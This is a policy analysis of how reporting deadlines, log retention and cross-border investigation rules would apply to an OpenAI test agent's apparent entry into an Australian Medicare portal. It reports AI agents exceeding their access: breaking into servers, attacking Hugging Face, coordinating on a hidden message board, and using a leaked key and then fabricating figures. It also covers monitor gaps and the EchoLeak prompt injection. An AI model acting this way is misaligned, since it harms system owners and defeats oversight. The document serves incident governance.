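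The independent experts whom Australia's Joint Select Committee wants to place inside AI companies would also report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). They could report incidents that a company would rather keep quiet, but only if they noticed them. Even OpenAI's own security team did not notice the Medicare entry until August.

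### The affected organisation and the authorities

KBC reports that Kwon told the committee OpenAI's staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their "technical counterparties". They were partly right, because only the owner of a system can repair it, and a government agency that hears of the flaw first can do little except pass the message on.

If a developer notifies only the owner of the affected system, the owner decides whether to tell anyone else. The Australian Signals Directorate heard about the Medicare entry five and a half days after OpenAI's email arrived, though it was the body most likely to ask whether the same agents had visited other government sites. A developer should therefore send the same notice to the affected organisation and to one national authority at the same time. This matters most when the developer cannot tell who owns the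 system behind an internet address, because the authority can usually find out.

### When the clock starts

A 72-hour deadline means little unless the law specifies when it starts. The Medicare case has four possible starting points.

- **The event.** The agent entered the portal on 19 June, so the report was due on 22 June.
- **Suspicion.** Somebody, or some program, at OpenAI first marked the run as suspicious during the review that began in July. OpenAI has not published that date.
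- **Awareness.** OpenAI's security team had documented the entry by 12 August, so the report was due by 15 August.
- **Confirmation.** Services Australia and its penetration testers confirmed the flaw on 15 September, so the report was due on 18 September.

OpenAI's email of 10 September was 80 days late on the earliest of these dates and eight days early on the last.

Starting the reporting period at the event is unfair, because the period can end before the company knows that anything happened. But if it starts only when the company confirms the incident, the company can delay the deadline by investigating for longer. Under that rule, Kwon's explanation that OpenAI wanted more facts first would be a good defence.

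Australian privacy law comes close to allowing this. An organisation that suspects an eligible data breach must take reasonable steps to finish assessing it within 30 days, and must notify as soon as practicable once it has reasonable grounds to believe that a breach occurred. If the scheme had applied, 30 days from 12 August would have ended on 11 September, and OpenAI could have claimed that it was still within the assessment period when it sent its email.

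Under most of the newer laws, the reporting period starts somewhere between suspicion and awareness. Guidance on the GDPR treats an organisation as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has compromised personal data. The version of New York's RAISE Act passed in June 2025 counted 72 hours from learning of an incident, or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. When Governor Hochul announced the amended deal that December, her office described the 72 hours as running from "determining that an incident occurred". The December wording could give a company with a slow legal department weeks longer to report.

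Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer of general-purpose AI must report an incident if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm. The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so merely reading about a hack in the newspaper does not start it. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided that developers don't have to finish an investigation before they count as aware of their model's involvement.

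The law should also treat a company as aware of an incident once any employee whose job includes handling incidents knows about it. Altman did not mention the breach when he met Marles, the deputy prime minister, in early September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, Kwon explained that Altman did not know about it, although others in the company did. If only senior executives' awareness counted, a company could avoid the duty to report by not telling them.

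AI reviewers further complicate the question of when a company knew about an incident. If one of the models OpenAI uses to search its logs flags a run on Monday and no employee opens the flag for three weeks, the company will argue that nobody knew. A statute could avoid this argument by treating a flag from a monitoring system as suspicion and allowing a short fixed period, perhaps two days, for a person to look at it.

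### Why an awareness clock rewards not looking

If two developers' agents break into the same number of foreign servers, the developer that searches its logs every day has 72 hours to report each break-in it finds, while one that deletes or ignores its logs never becomes aware of the break-ins and so doesn't have to report them. The careless developer saves the cost of the search and also looks safer to customers and regulators, because its name appears in fewer reports.

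This incentive already exists in milder form. OpenAI now has to send awkward notices to other organisations because of its expensive review of its logs. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had gone through "hundreds of millions of transcripts", according to KBC. A developer may have disclosed no incidents because it had none or because it did not search for them.

Legislators can respond by imposing a duty to monitor, which makes failing to look for incidents an offence in itself. The Commission takes a similar view in its draft guidance on serious incidents. It considers it essential to track relevant information before a provider becomes aware of an incident, because by then the evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

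The monitoring duty in the EU's code of practice would fit the Medicare case badly. Companies that sign the code agree to track serious incidents over a model's entire life, but the methods the code refers to are mainly those of "post-market monitoring", which it defines as starting when the model goes on the market. It also lists sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases. An internal model was responsible for the Medicare entry, and no newspaper had heard of it. A useful monitoring duty would have to cover the developer's own training and evaluation runs.

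The other response is a "should have known" standard, which American health privacy rules already use. They treat a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew about it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". A company therefore can't put off the reporting deadline by failing to search, and a regulator or court decides on the facts whether it should have known.

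On the Medicare facts, the question would be when a diligent developer would have noticed an agent running commands on an Australian government server. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a forum commentary, quotes the company's admission that an internal team had observed disallowed internet access by its agents as early as late May, and that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The admission concerned the run-up to the Hugging Face attack, so it does not prove that OpenAI should have caught the Medicare entry in June, but a regulator would still want to know why nobody had started looking.

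The main weakness of the standard is that it invites judgement in hindsight. A break-in looks obvious once somebody has found the right log among several billion, and companies could reasonably complain that they do not know in advance how much searching is enough. A statute can reduce this uncertainty by setting a deadline. For example, it might require developers to scan each agent run for unauthorised outside access within 14 days, and treat them as aware of anything a competent scan would have found by then. For a run on 19 June, the 14 days would end on 3 July, and a 72-hour notice would be due on 6 July.

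Such a rule would have been hard to meet in June. It may be easier now. Kwon testified that OpenAI monitors models in real time during training tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model interacts with the internet in a way it shouldn't. Outsiders have not verified how well the alarm works.

### Deadlines in existing law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The code of practice sets those deadlines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act. OpenAI has signed it.

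The last column of the table shows when each deadline would fall for OpenAI, counting from 12 August, whether or not the law binds OpenAI or the incident meets the law's definition.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | First report | Later reports | Medicare date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, with Article 55 | Model provider to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution | 17 August |
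| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Developer may amend its report | 27 August |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Frontier developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not a staged scheme like the EU's | 15 August |
| NIS2 (EU) | Affected organisation to the national cyber response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours; fuller notification in 72 | Final report a month after the notification | 13 and 15 August |
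| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (Australia) | Operator to the Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours for a significant impact; 72 for a lesser one | Written record after an oral report | By 13 August, or 15 August |

The first row follows the wording of the code. The other rows are summaries, and a company should check the current statutes before relying on them, especially New York's, which legislators amended after passing it. Illinois' SB 315 defines an incident the same way as the California and New York laws, but its deadline can't be inferred from theirs, because California allows 15 days and New York three. The only reliable source for the Illinois deadline is the enrolled act.

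OpenAI's email would have been late under every rule in the table, by 14 days under the most lenient and about four weeks under the strictest. The delay may have been longer, because these figures count from 12 August, the date by which the security team had documented the entry, and somebody may have known earlier.

The delay mattered because anyone who found the flaw could have exploited it. OpenAI knew from 12 August how to run commands on an Australian government server without a password, but Services Australia was unaware of the flaw for most of the time before it took the portal offline on 15 September. A notice on 15 August would have given the agency 26 more days to fix the flaw.

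Whether the agency met the same deadlines depends on when it became aware of the flaw. Its staff opened the email at 2.12pm on 11 September. If that made them aware, an early warning under a rule like NIS2 was due the next afternoon and a full notification on the afternoon of 14 September. They told the Signals Directorate at 5.26pm on 15 September, more than a day after the later deadline. If they became aware only when they confirmed the flaw, they reported it the same day. A law that started the clock later for the government than for the developer would be hard to defend, so the government will probably want the same start for both.

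Australia has not yet chosen a reporting deadline. Seventy-two hours from reasonable suspicion would match existing practice in cyber security and leave time for an initial check. The deadline should be much shorter when an agent is still active, because the notice can then stop the damage.

### What belongs in the first report

Short deadlines are tolerable only if the first report can also be short. The EU's code requires a good deal in that report: the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, a description of the material that shows the model's involvement, the company's response, and anything the company recommends that the authorities do. Root-cause analysis and patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, can come later. Companies report "to the best of their knowledge" and record what they do not yet know.

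California's form is much simpler. It covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Under NIS2, the 24-hour warning has to indicate little more than whether the incident may have been malicious and whether it could affect other countries.

None of these was designed for an agent that has entered someone else's server. The recipient of such a notice first needs to stop the access and find the traces, so an Australian form might require:

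- a statement that the company's own model entered the system, and whether it is still running;
- the addresses the requests came from and went to, with times and a time zone;
- how the agent got in;
- what it read, copied, changed or left behind, with each item marked as known, suspected or unknown;
- whether it obtained passwords or keys;
- whether the company has frozen the logs, and whom to call.

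Stating the time zone would save trouble, because the Medicare entry has a different date in San Francisco and in Canberra, and an analyst with the wrong date would search the wrong day's logs. The opening statement would prevent a more serious misunderstanding. A clerk who reads that "an OpenAI model identified a way" into a server might file the notice with the other tip-offs, whereas "our model entered your server" clearly describes an incident.

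The company can report the cause, the failed safeguards, the search for other victims and the repairs later. Under the EU's code, a company that keeps an incident open postpones its final report, but it still has to send an update every four weeks.

### Reports that are early and wrong

The usual argument against short deadlines is that companies will report before they understand what happened. They may blame the wrong model, name the wrong victim or frighten people about a breach that turns out to be nothing. An agency might take a public service offline because of a mistaken warning. Company lawyers also know that an incorrect statement to a government can cause more trouble than a late one.

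The Medicare case is poor evidence that waiting makes a report more reliable. OpenAI took 29 days to send its email and still had to change what it said about credentials later. A report on 15 August with the credentials marked "unknown" would have been earlier and more accurate, and the agency could have changed its passwords as a precaution.

Kwon gave up the argument when he conceded that it is better to inform people with partial information. In KBC's account, he went further and described a new practice: "Even if we don't fully understand the situation, we are just going to notify". The company's 48-hour notice of the New South Wales parks incident shows that it can work at roughly this speed, though this is only one case and the company was under intense political pressure.

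A provisional report is likely to cause alarm mainly if it is made public. Under the EU's code, reports go to the AI Office and national authorities rather than the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If officials keep a provisional report confidential, it can be wrong for a few days without frightening patients.

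OpenAI's own timetable is for publication. On 16 September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which any employee may flag an incident and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. Two have the targets of six and twelve business days that Gallagher's staff had noticed. OpenAI set no fixed timetable for larger investigations, including those that may require notifying third parties.

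This leaves out the cases a foreign government cares about most. CNA reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track. The Medicare entry presumably would have too, because it also involved a third party. The company's six-day promise can therefore cover a model that hid a mistake from its user but not one that entered a government server.

The framework is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", because it often waited to collect several cases in one report. OpenAI published six cases along with the framework. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the earliest discovery to 25 May, 114 days before publication. In one of the May cases, a model looking for earnings figures in a Californian county found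 an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.

All of this remains voluntary. OpenAI also has an *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* for telling other organisations about flaws in their software, but it reserves the right to deviate from its procedures and states that the policy confers no rights, so Services Australia could not have complained to anyone that OpenAI had broken it. Kwon seemed to accept the limits of this approach when he told the committee, according to The Straits Times, that "representatives of society need to make more decisions".

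### One incident in many countries

OpenAI has not published a list of the countries where the more than 100 organisations it notified are based. If there were 20 countries, each with its own reporting law, the company would have to send 20 first reports on different forms, with deadlines between 12 hours and 15 days, followed by 20 sets of updates. Staff who should be finding out what the agents did would often have to write these reports instead.

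Part of this duplication is easy to remove. The EU's code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period and it meets the deadline for the earliest. A developer whose agents used the same trick on 40 websites could send one description and a list of victims. The separate draft guidance on high-risk systems would remove overlap between laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the AI Act would require a company that already reports under an equivalent regime such as NIS2 to report only violations of fundamental rights.

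Governments can also reduce duplicate reporting. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal, run by the EU's cyber security agency, where one submission could satisfy several laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but the United States Congress has so far passed no such rule for frontier AI.

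A host country should be wary of letting a developer report only to its home country and relying on that country to inform others. OpenAI is working on ways to report safety incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, but those reports would be of no use to the Australian government unless somebody forwarded them. SB 53 permits California to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. The home country may also have reasons to delay, such as a criminal investigation or a wish to protect an important company.

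European law has firmer rules on forwarding reports, at least inside Europe. Under NIS2, when a significant incident concerns two or more member states, the authority that receives the report must inform the other affected states. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, an authority notified of a serious incident involving fundamental rights must tell the national bodies that protect those rights. The authority must also take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

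Australia could borrow that last idea for its own agencies. A developer would send one notice to the Signals Directorate and the affected organisation, and the Directorate would have, say, 24 hours to inform the AI Safety Institute, the National Office of Cyber Security and the responsible minister. The developer would not have to guess which parts of the government needed to know. In September, the institute heard about the Medicare entry on the ninth day, after one of the minister's staff texted Services Australia to ask whether anyone had told the institute.

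When an incident affects several countries, the developer should send the short first report directly to each of them, because each has servers to repair. The countries can share the long reports. One authority could lead the technical inquiry, and the developer could send the same root-cause analysis to everyone. Some governments will hesitate to circulate the full file because it may describe unrepaired flaws in another state's systems, so the lead authority would have to remove those details first. That would slow the sharing, but each country would already have the first report.

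## Which logs must be kept, for how long and at what cost

A duty to preserve logs does little without a duty to retain them routinely. Preservation starts only when somebody suspects an incident, and by then the company may have deleted the relevant logs. A developer that erased all its agent logs after seven days, but froze whatever remained whenever it suspected an incident, would fully comply with a preservation rule and usually have no logs of the incident left to freeze.

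Records can also disappear by accident. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, a team at the company noticed as early as May that agents in separate test environments were talking to each other on an improvised message board, but did not grasp what this meant. The agents' activity later crashed the service they were using, and OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the service. Some of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. A duty to preserve evidence would not have saved the board, because nobody at the time thought of it as evidence.

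### What an investigator needs from an agent run

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies which records would help establish each type of cause of an incident. The cause may be how the developer built the agent, the circumstances of the run (such as a vague task or a malicious web page), or a mistake by the agent, such as overlooking a warning.

They test the idea on EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. From the public advisories they could tell that the filters had failed, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, none of which was public.

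The table below adapts their list and adds network traffic and staff decisions, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats as part of the organisational context an investigator needs.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: the task, the developer's standing orders, the agent's permissions | Whether anyone asked for the access or prohibited it | How the model interpreted them |
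| Model version, settings and surrounding software | Which model acted, and which other runs may have the same fault | Whether a repeat run would go the same way |
| Outputs, including written reasoning | What plan the agent wrote down before it acted | Whether that reasoning really produced the action |
| Tool calls and their results | Which commands the agent sent and what came back | Side effects that the tool did not report |
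| Network traffic | Which outside machines the agent contacted, when, and how much data moved | The content, if the connection was encrypted |
| Monitor alerts | When the company's software first flagged the run | Whether anyone read the alert |
| Staff decisions | Who knew, when they knew, and why they waited | What people said but did not write down |

OpenAI changed its account of what happened to the credentials in the Medicare case. The tool results would settle the question, because if the portal returned a password, it should appear in them. Staff records would show whether reviewers missed the password in August or saw it and left it out of the email. Records of alerts and staff decisions would also establish when the company became aware of the incident, and therefore when a reporting deadline starts.

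The model itself is also evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that an investigator may have to re-run an incident, which requires the same model version and surrounding software. The June events happened during what OpenAI calls "internal training and evaluation", and a model's weights change during training. The developer would therefore have to keep a copy of the weights from the day of the incident, or at least the nearest saved copy.

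Requiring developers to keep only the runs that their monitors flag would cost less, but monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were faults in commercial services, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate for agents that break into servers. But OpenAI found the Medicare entry by reviewing old runs, which it could not have done if it had kept only those its monitors had flagged.

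### How long, on the Medicare dates

Counting from the entry on 19 June, Australian time, as day 0:

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 July | A 30-day retention period ends |
| 31 | 20 July | OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its own agents |
| 54 | 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare entry |
| 83 | 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
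| 89 | 16 September | The Australian Signals Directorate first contacts OpenAI |
| 90 | 17 September | A 90-day retention period ends |
| 95 | 22 September | Date set for the call with OpenAI's security team |
| 180 | 16 December | A 180-day retention period ends |

With 30-day retention, OpenAI would have deleted the log the day before it had any reason to look for it. With 90-day retention, it would have found the entry in time. But if it had not suspended deletion, the log would have expired one day after the Directorate's first contact and five days before the call with the security team, so an official who asked for the tool results on that call would have been too late.

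A preservation duty changes this arithmetic. If OpenAI had frozen the log on 12 August, even 60 days of routine retention would have been enough. The freeze therefore has to start when the developer suspects an incident, without waiting for a request from a government that may not know about it yet. (Requests from foreign governments also take time to cross borders.)

The New South Wales parks case suggests that logs should be kept for more than 90 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), relaying a report in *The Guardian*, dates the access to June and the discovery to 29 September, 91 to 120 days later. A 90-day rule would therefore have allowed OpenAI to delete the log before anyone found the incident.

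OpenAI evidently keeps at least some records for much longer. Kwon told the parliamentary committee in October that the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, more than ten months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* quotes the company as "working back through the records month by month". A review in that order reaches the oldest logs last, but a routine deletion schedule would remove them first. Developers should therefore suspend deletion of logs from the whole period under review as soon as any large review starts.

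These dates suggest keeping the logs of any run that could reach a live outside system for at least 180 days, though a year would be safer. The 180-day minimum covers both Australian cases and leaves 85 days after the planned call.

The Medicare case does not show how long incidents usually stay hidden. OpenAI searched its records because of the Hugging Face attack, and without that attack the entry might have gone unnoticed for a year. The known cases are also a biased sample, because an incident seldom becomes known if the developer deletes its log before anyone looks. Lawmakers should treat the observed gaps between incident and discovery as a lower bound and revise the retention period once mandatory reports provide better data.

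### What existing rules require

India already combines three of the duties that Australia is considering. CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, issued directions in April 2022 under the Information Technology Act. They apply to service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government bodies, which must:

- report listed cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them or hearing of them from someone else;
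- enable logs on all their information and communications systems and keep them securely for a rolling 180 days;
- hand those logs over with an incident report, or when CERT-In orders it;
- name a point of contact for CERT-In and keep the details up to date;
- synchronise their clocks with Indian government time servers or an equally accurate source.

The list of incidents includes unauthorised access to systems or data, whether or not the data is personal. Failure to comply can lead to up to a year in prison.

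According to CERT-In's FAQ, the directions also apply to foreign companies that serve users in India, even those with no office there, and such companies must name a contact. The directions require companies to keep the logs within Indian jurisdiction, but the FAQ allows storage abroad as long as the company can produce the logs within a reasonable time. This is a sensible compromise, because a host country needs access to the logs more than it needs them stored on its territory. But the FAQ is only guidance, so a company relying on it has less protection than if the directions themselves allowed storage abroad.

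The Indian rules have two gaps as a template for AI regulation. First, they were written for organisations that suffer an attack, so it is unclear whether a developer must report that its own agent attacked somebody else. Second, CERT-In's guidance lists examples of logs from a conventional network, such as firewall, web server and application logs. A company could keep all of these and still delete the agent's instructions and reasoning.

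The directions also require providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet address, to keep customer records for five years. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India in 2022 rather than comply.

The United States has a preservation rule on paper. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators in sectors such as energy and health care to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and preserve the relevant data. Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under CISA's April 2024 proposal, the duty to preserve data would begin when the operator reasonably believes an incident has occurred and end two years after the operator's last required report. It would cover log entries, copies of memory and disks, network data and any forensic report. The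 US defence department sets a much shorter preservation period in its contracts.

CISA's proposed rule would require operators to preserve the records they already have, but not to create or routinely retain logs, so an operator that logs nothing would have nothing to preserve. The duty takes effect only with a final regulation. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026, so relying on the two-year period depends on checking that a final rule is in force and has kept it.

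Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act require "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically, and require their providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use these systems. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of an incident's causes. An experimental general-purpose model in a developer's laboratory is not normally a high-risk system, so these rules would not have covered the June run.

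Developers of the most capable models fall under Article 55, which requires them to document serious incidents but sets no retention period. Signatories to the EU's code of practice agree to keep this documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. This commitment applies only once someone has identified an incident, and the code does not require developers to keep the raw logs of ordinary runs before then. Of these rules, only India's sets a fixed retention period that applies whether or not someone has already classified the system or the event.

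### Showing that nobody has changed a log

The developer stores the log and has an interest in what it shows, so an investigator will want some assurance that nobody has edited it.

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a fingerprint of 256 bits, whatever the size of the file. If someone changes a single character, the fingerprint comes out completely different, and no one knows a practical way to construct another file that matches. A workable scheme for agent logs has four steps:

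1. When a run ends, software that the agent cannot reach closes the log and calculates its hash.
2. The calculation includes the hash of the previous log, so that the logs form a chain. Removing or inserting one would change every later value.
3. Each day the developer sends the latest hash to an outside body, which signs it with the date and time.
4. If an investigator later asks for a log, she recalculates the hashes and compares them with the values that the outside body holds.

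The hash deposited each day is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about what the agents did, so the developer can hardly object on grounds of cost or secrecy. The deposits must be daily, however. If OpenAI had deposited a hash only in September, it could have proved that nobody altered the log after September, but not that nobody had altered it in the months before.

Hashing also cannot show that the log was accurate or complete when it was hashed. A tool might fail to record a request, or a developer might leave some runs out of the chain. The best check is a second log kept by a different party. Services Australia's staff compared their own server records with OpenAI's account in September. Comparing such records with the full agent log would expose requests that appear in only one of the two.

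That comparison requires the clocks to agree. The two dates in the Medicare entry show why CERT-In's rule on clock synchronisation is useful. Logs should record times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is the same everywhere.

The developer should also keep records of who opened, copied or deleted a log, and store them where the people who manage the logs cannot edit them. A hash can reveal that a file is missing but cannot restore it, so a third party, such as an evidence custodian, should hold a full copy of the relevant logs once an incident is suspected. Copying all logs would be expensive and would create a second target for theft.

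### Storage is cheap and reading is expensive

OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records for unauthorised access or changes to websites, actions involving passwords, and sensitive credentials, according to The News International. Reading the records without a break would take one person 66 million years.

The half-million dollars a day is the cost of searching logs, so an opponent of retention rules would be wrong to cite it as the cost of keeping them. It works out at about US$3 per hour for each of the roughly 7,000 dedicated processors. This is close to a commercial rental price, so most of the money probably goes on computing.

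Storage costs far less than the review. At Amazon's 2025 list prices of roughly two US cents per gigabyte a month, storing 50 petabytes would cost about US$1 million a month, as much as two days of the review. Amazon's cheapest archive would cost around US$50,000 a month, though retrieving the data takes hours and costs extra. A company of OpenAI's size presumably pays less than list price. A frontier developer can therefore afford to keep logs for 180 days or a year, and a smaller developer would pay less because it has fewer runs to store.

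The cost of reading logs is a stronger objection to the duty to monitor than to the duty to retain. At the current rate the review costs at least US$15 million a month. A developer that scanned each run as it finished would have to read the same material, but it would spread the expense and find an intrusion while the agent might still be active. It could first use a simple program to list every outside address that received a request and filter out the runs that contacted only the developer's own machines. AI models could then read the rest. OpenAI has not published how much of its 50 petabytes such a filter would exclude.

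### User chats and the *New York Times* order

Logs of conversations with the public pose a harder problem, because they also record what users told the AI model. A copyright case against OpenAI shows what can happen when a developer has a legal duty to keep such logs.

*The New York Times* and other publishers accuse OpenAI of using their articles without permission. They wanted evidence of ChatGPT's answers and worried that people who had used it to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

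It covered the free version of ChatGPT, the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It left out the Enterprise and Edu products and customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their content. OpenAI ordinarily removed deleted chats within 30 days.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, conflicted with privacy laws and imposed a heavy engineering burden for mostly irrelevant material. Users tried to intervene, and one called the order mass surveillance, but Wang turned them down. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The parties later agreed to end it, and in October Wang released OpenAI from preserving new data from 26 September 2025 onward. The company still had to retain the data it had already set aside and keep preserving data from certain accounts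 that the publishers had flagged.

For about four and a half months, Wang's order in a private dispute over newspaper articles suspended deletion for a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The order froze a whole category of data because nobody could say in advance which chats would matter. After an agentic cyber incident, the developer can usually identify the run, the model version and the other runs that contacted the same address, so a statute can limit the freeze to data about these.

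Keeping logs also leads to further demands for them. In a separate ruling in November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld this in January 2026. Removing identifying details may not be enough, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. A retention statute should therefore restrict other uses of the logs.

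Companies already vary retention by risk. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. They recommend a default period that the developer extends when an investigation needs it, and longer storage for agents that handle money or can access accounts. A 30-day default may be a fair balance for someone asking about a rash, but it is too short for a customer's agent that can run commands on the internet.

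Zero data retention is the hardest case, because the developer may have no content to search. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* acknowledges that some risks become visible only over a long task, such as when an agent continues after being told to stop. It also notes that providers of some recent frontier models have required customers to let them retain sensitive content for safety monitoring. OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, is supposed to provide the monitoring without giving up zero retention. Even if it works, an alert does not replace the log an investigator would need afterwards. A statute could let zero-retention customers keep the full log themselves, provided they preserve it for the same period and produce it after an incident.

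### Personal data in the logs of test agents

The logs of a developer's own test agents raise fewer of these problems. The Medicare run began when OpenAI gave its model a question about spending on skin medicines. No patient or customer had confided anything, OpenAI had not promised anyone deletion, and it could keep the instructions for a year without holding personal information. Since the known Australian incidents all came from internal runs, a legislator could start with a strict rule for logs of such runs and take longer to decide on rules for user chats.

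These logs still contain personal data, however. Developers may base test questions on real conversations, an agent that browses the web collects names and addresses, and staff records identify employees. In the worst case, an agent would break into a server that holds patient files. The tool results could then contain those files, which would make the developer's log a second copy of the stolen records. Victims would reasonably want that copy deleted, but investigators would need it to establish whose records the agent had taken.

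In that case, the developer should move the sensitive results into a separate encrypted store, record everyone who opens it, and delete the contents once the affected organisation and the investigating authority both agree in writing. The developer can keep the hash, which proves that the file existed without disclosing its contents. Stolen passwords and internal government files should be handled the same way because, although they are not personal data, they would be useful to another intruder.

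The GDPR allows a company to process personal data to comply with a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. A log retention statute from a country outside the EU, such as Australia, would not count. Where the GDPR applies to a log, the developer would need another ground, most likely its legitimate interest in security, and would have to show that it kept no more data than that interest required. This would be easier to show under a statute that set a fixed retention period and covered only runs with outside access than under an order to keep everything.

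## Helping a foreign government investigate

OpenAI, a company in the United States, owns the log of the Medicare run, so Australian officials could see only what it chose to show them. The company did cooperate. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes a spokesperson saying it was "providing technical information to support their investigations". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Services Australia had several discussions with OpenAI on Saturday 19 September, three days before the scheduled call with the San Francisco team.

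When Albanese disclosed the breach, he also announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the investigation was meant to establish, among other things, which other government systems were affected. This was hard for Australian investigators to determine, because a server log rarely shows whose agent sent a request. OpenAI found the next case to emerge, at the New South Wales parks service, in its own review.

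A duty to "support an investigation" could mean anything from taking a phone call to giving a foreign inspector a staff pass, so a statute has to specify what the developer must do.

### Five kinds of support

| Support | What the host government gains | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | A quick account of what happened | Early answers may be wrong, and opponents may quote them in court |
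| Handing over logs | Facts it can check against its own server records | Disclosure of trade secrets and of flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Making engineers available | An explanation of the entries, and of who decided what | Staff may reveal legal advice or incriminate the company |
| Rerunning the event under supervision | Evidence of whether the behaviour was a fluke | Disclosure of what the model can do; staff and computing time |
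| Giving inspectors access to systems | A chance to find records the company did not mention | Exposure of other products, customers' data and model weights |

Officials can investigate best when they have both the developer's answers and its logs. OpenAI's first answer about credentials differed from its later one, and an official with only the answers could not have known which to believe. But a raw agent log is full of internal tool names and settings that mean little to an outsider, so the official would also need an hour with an engineer who had worked on the run.

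A supervised rerun takes more preparation:

1. The agency sets up a copy of its server, as it was on the day, on a closed network.
2. The developer loads the same model version with the same instructions and tools.
3. They run the task many times, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, and count the break-ins.
4. They change one thing, such as restoring a missing safeguard, and count again.

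Suppose the agent broke in during 40 of 100 runs without the safeguard and 2 of 100 runs with it. Investigators would then have good evidence that the missing safeguard mattered, which the log of a single run could not provide.

The host government has to preserve evidence too. Services Australia was working on repairs on 14 September, the day before it confirmed the flaw, and by 16 September its executives were considering how to retire the portal. These were sensible precautions, but nobody can faithfully reproduce the incident without a copy of the old server.

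### What developers have reason to protect

An agent log can contain the developer's standing instructions, the design of its tools and the model's written reasoning, all of which could be useful to a competitor. It may also contain a working method of attack. Developers can reasonably doubt that a government will keep this information confidential. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia, and the minister later tabled official correspondence about the breach. A law that demands logs should therefore exempt them from freedom of information requests and limit who may read them, at least until the owner of the affected system has fixed the flaw.

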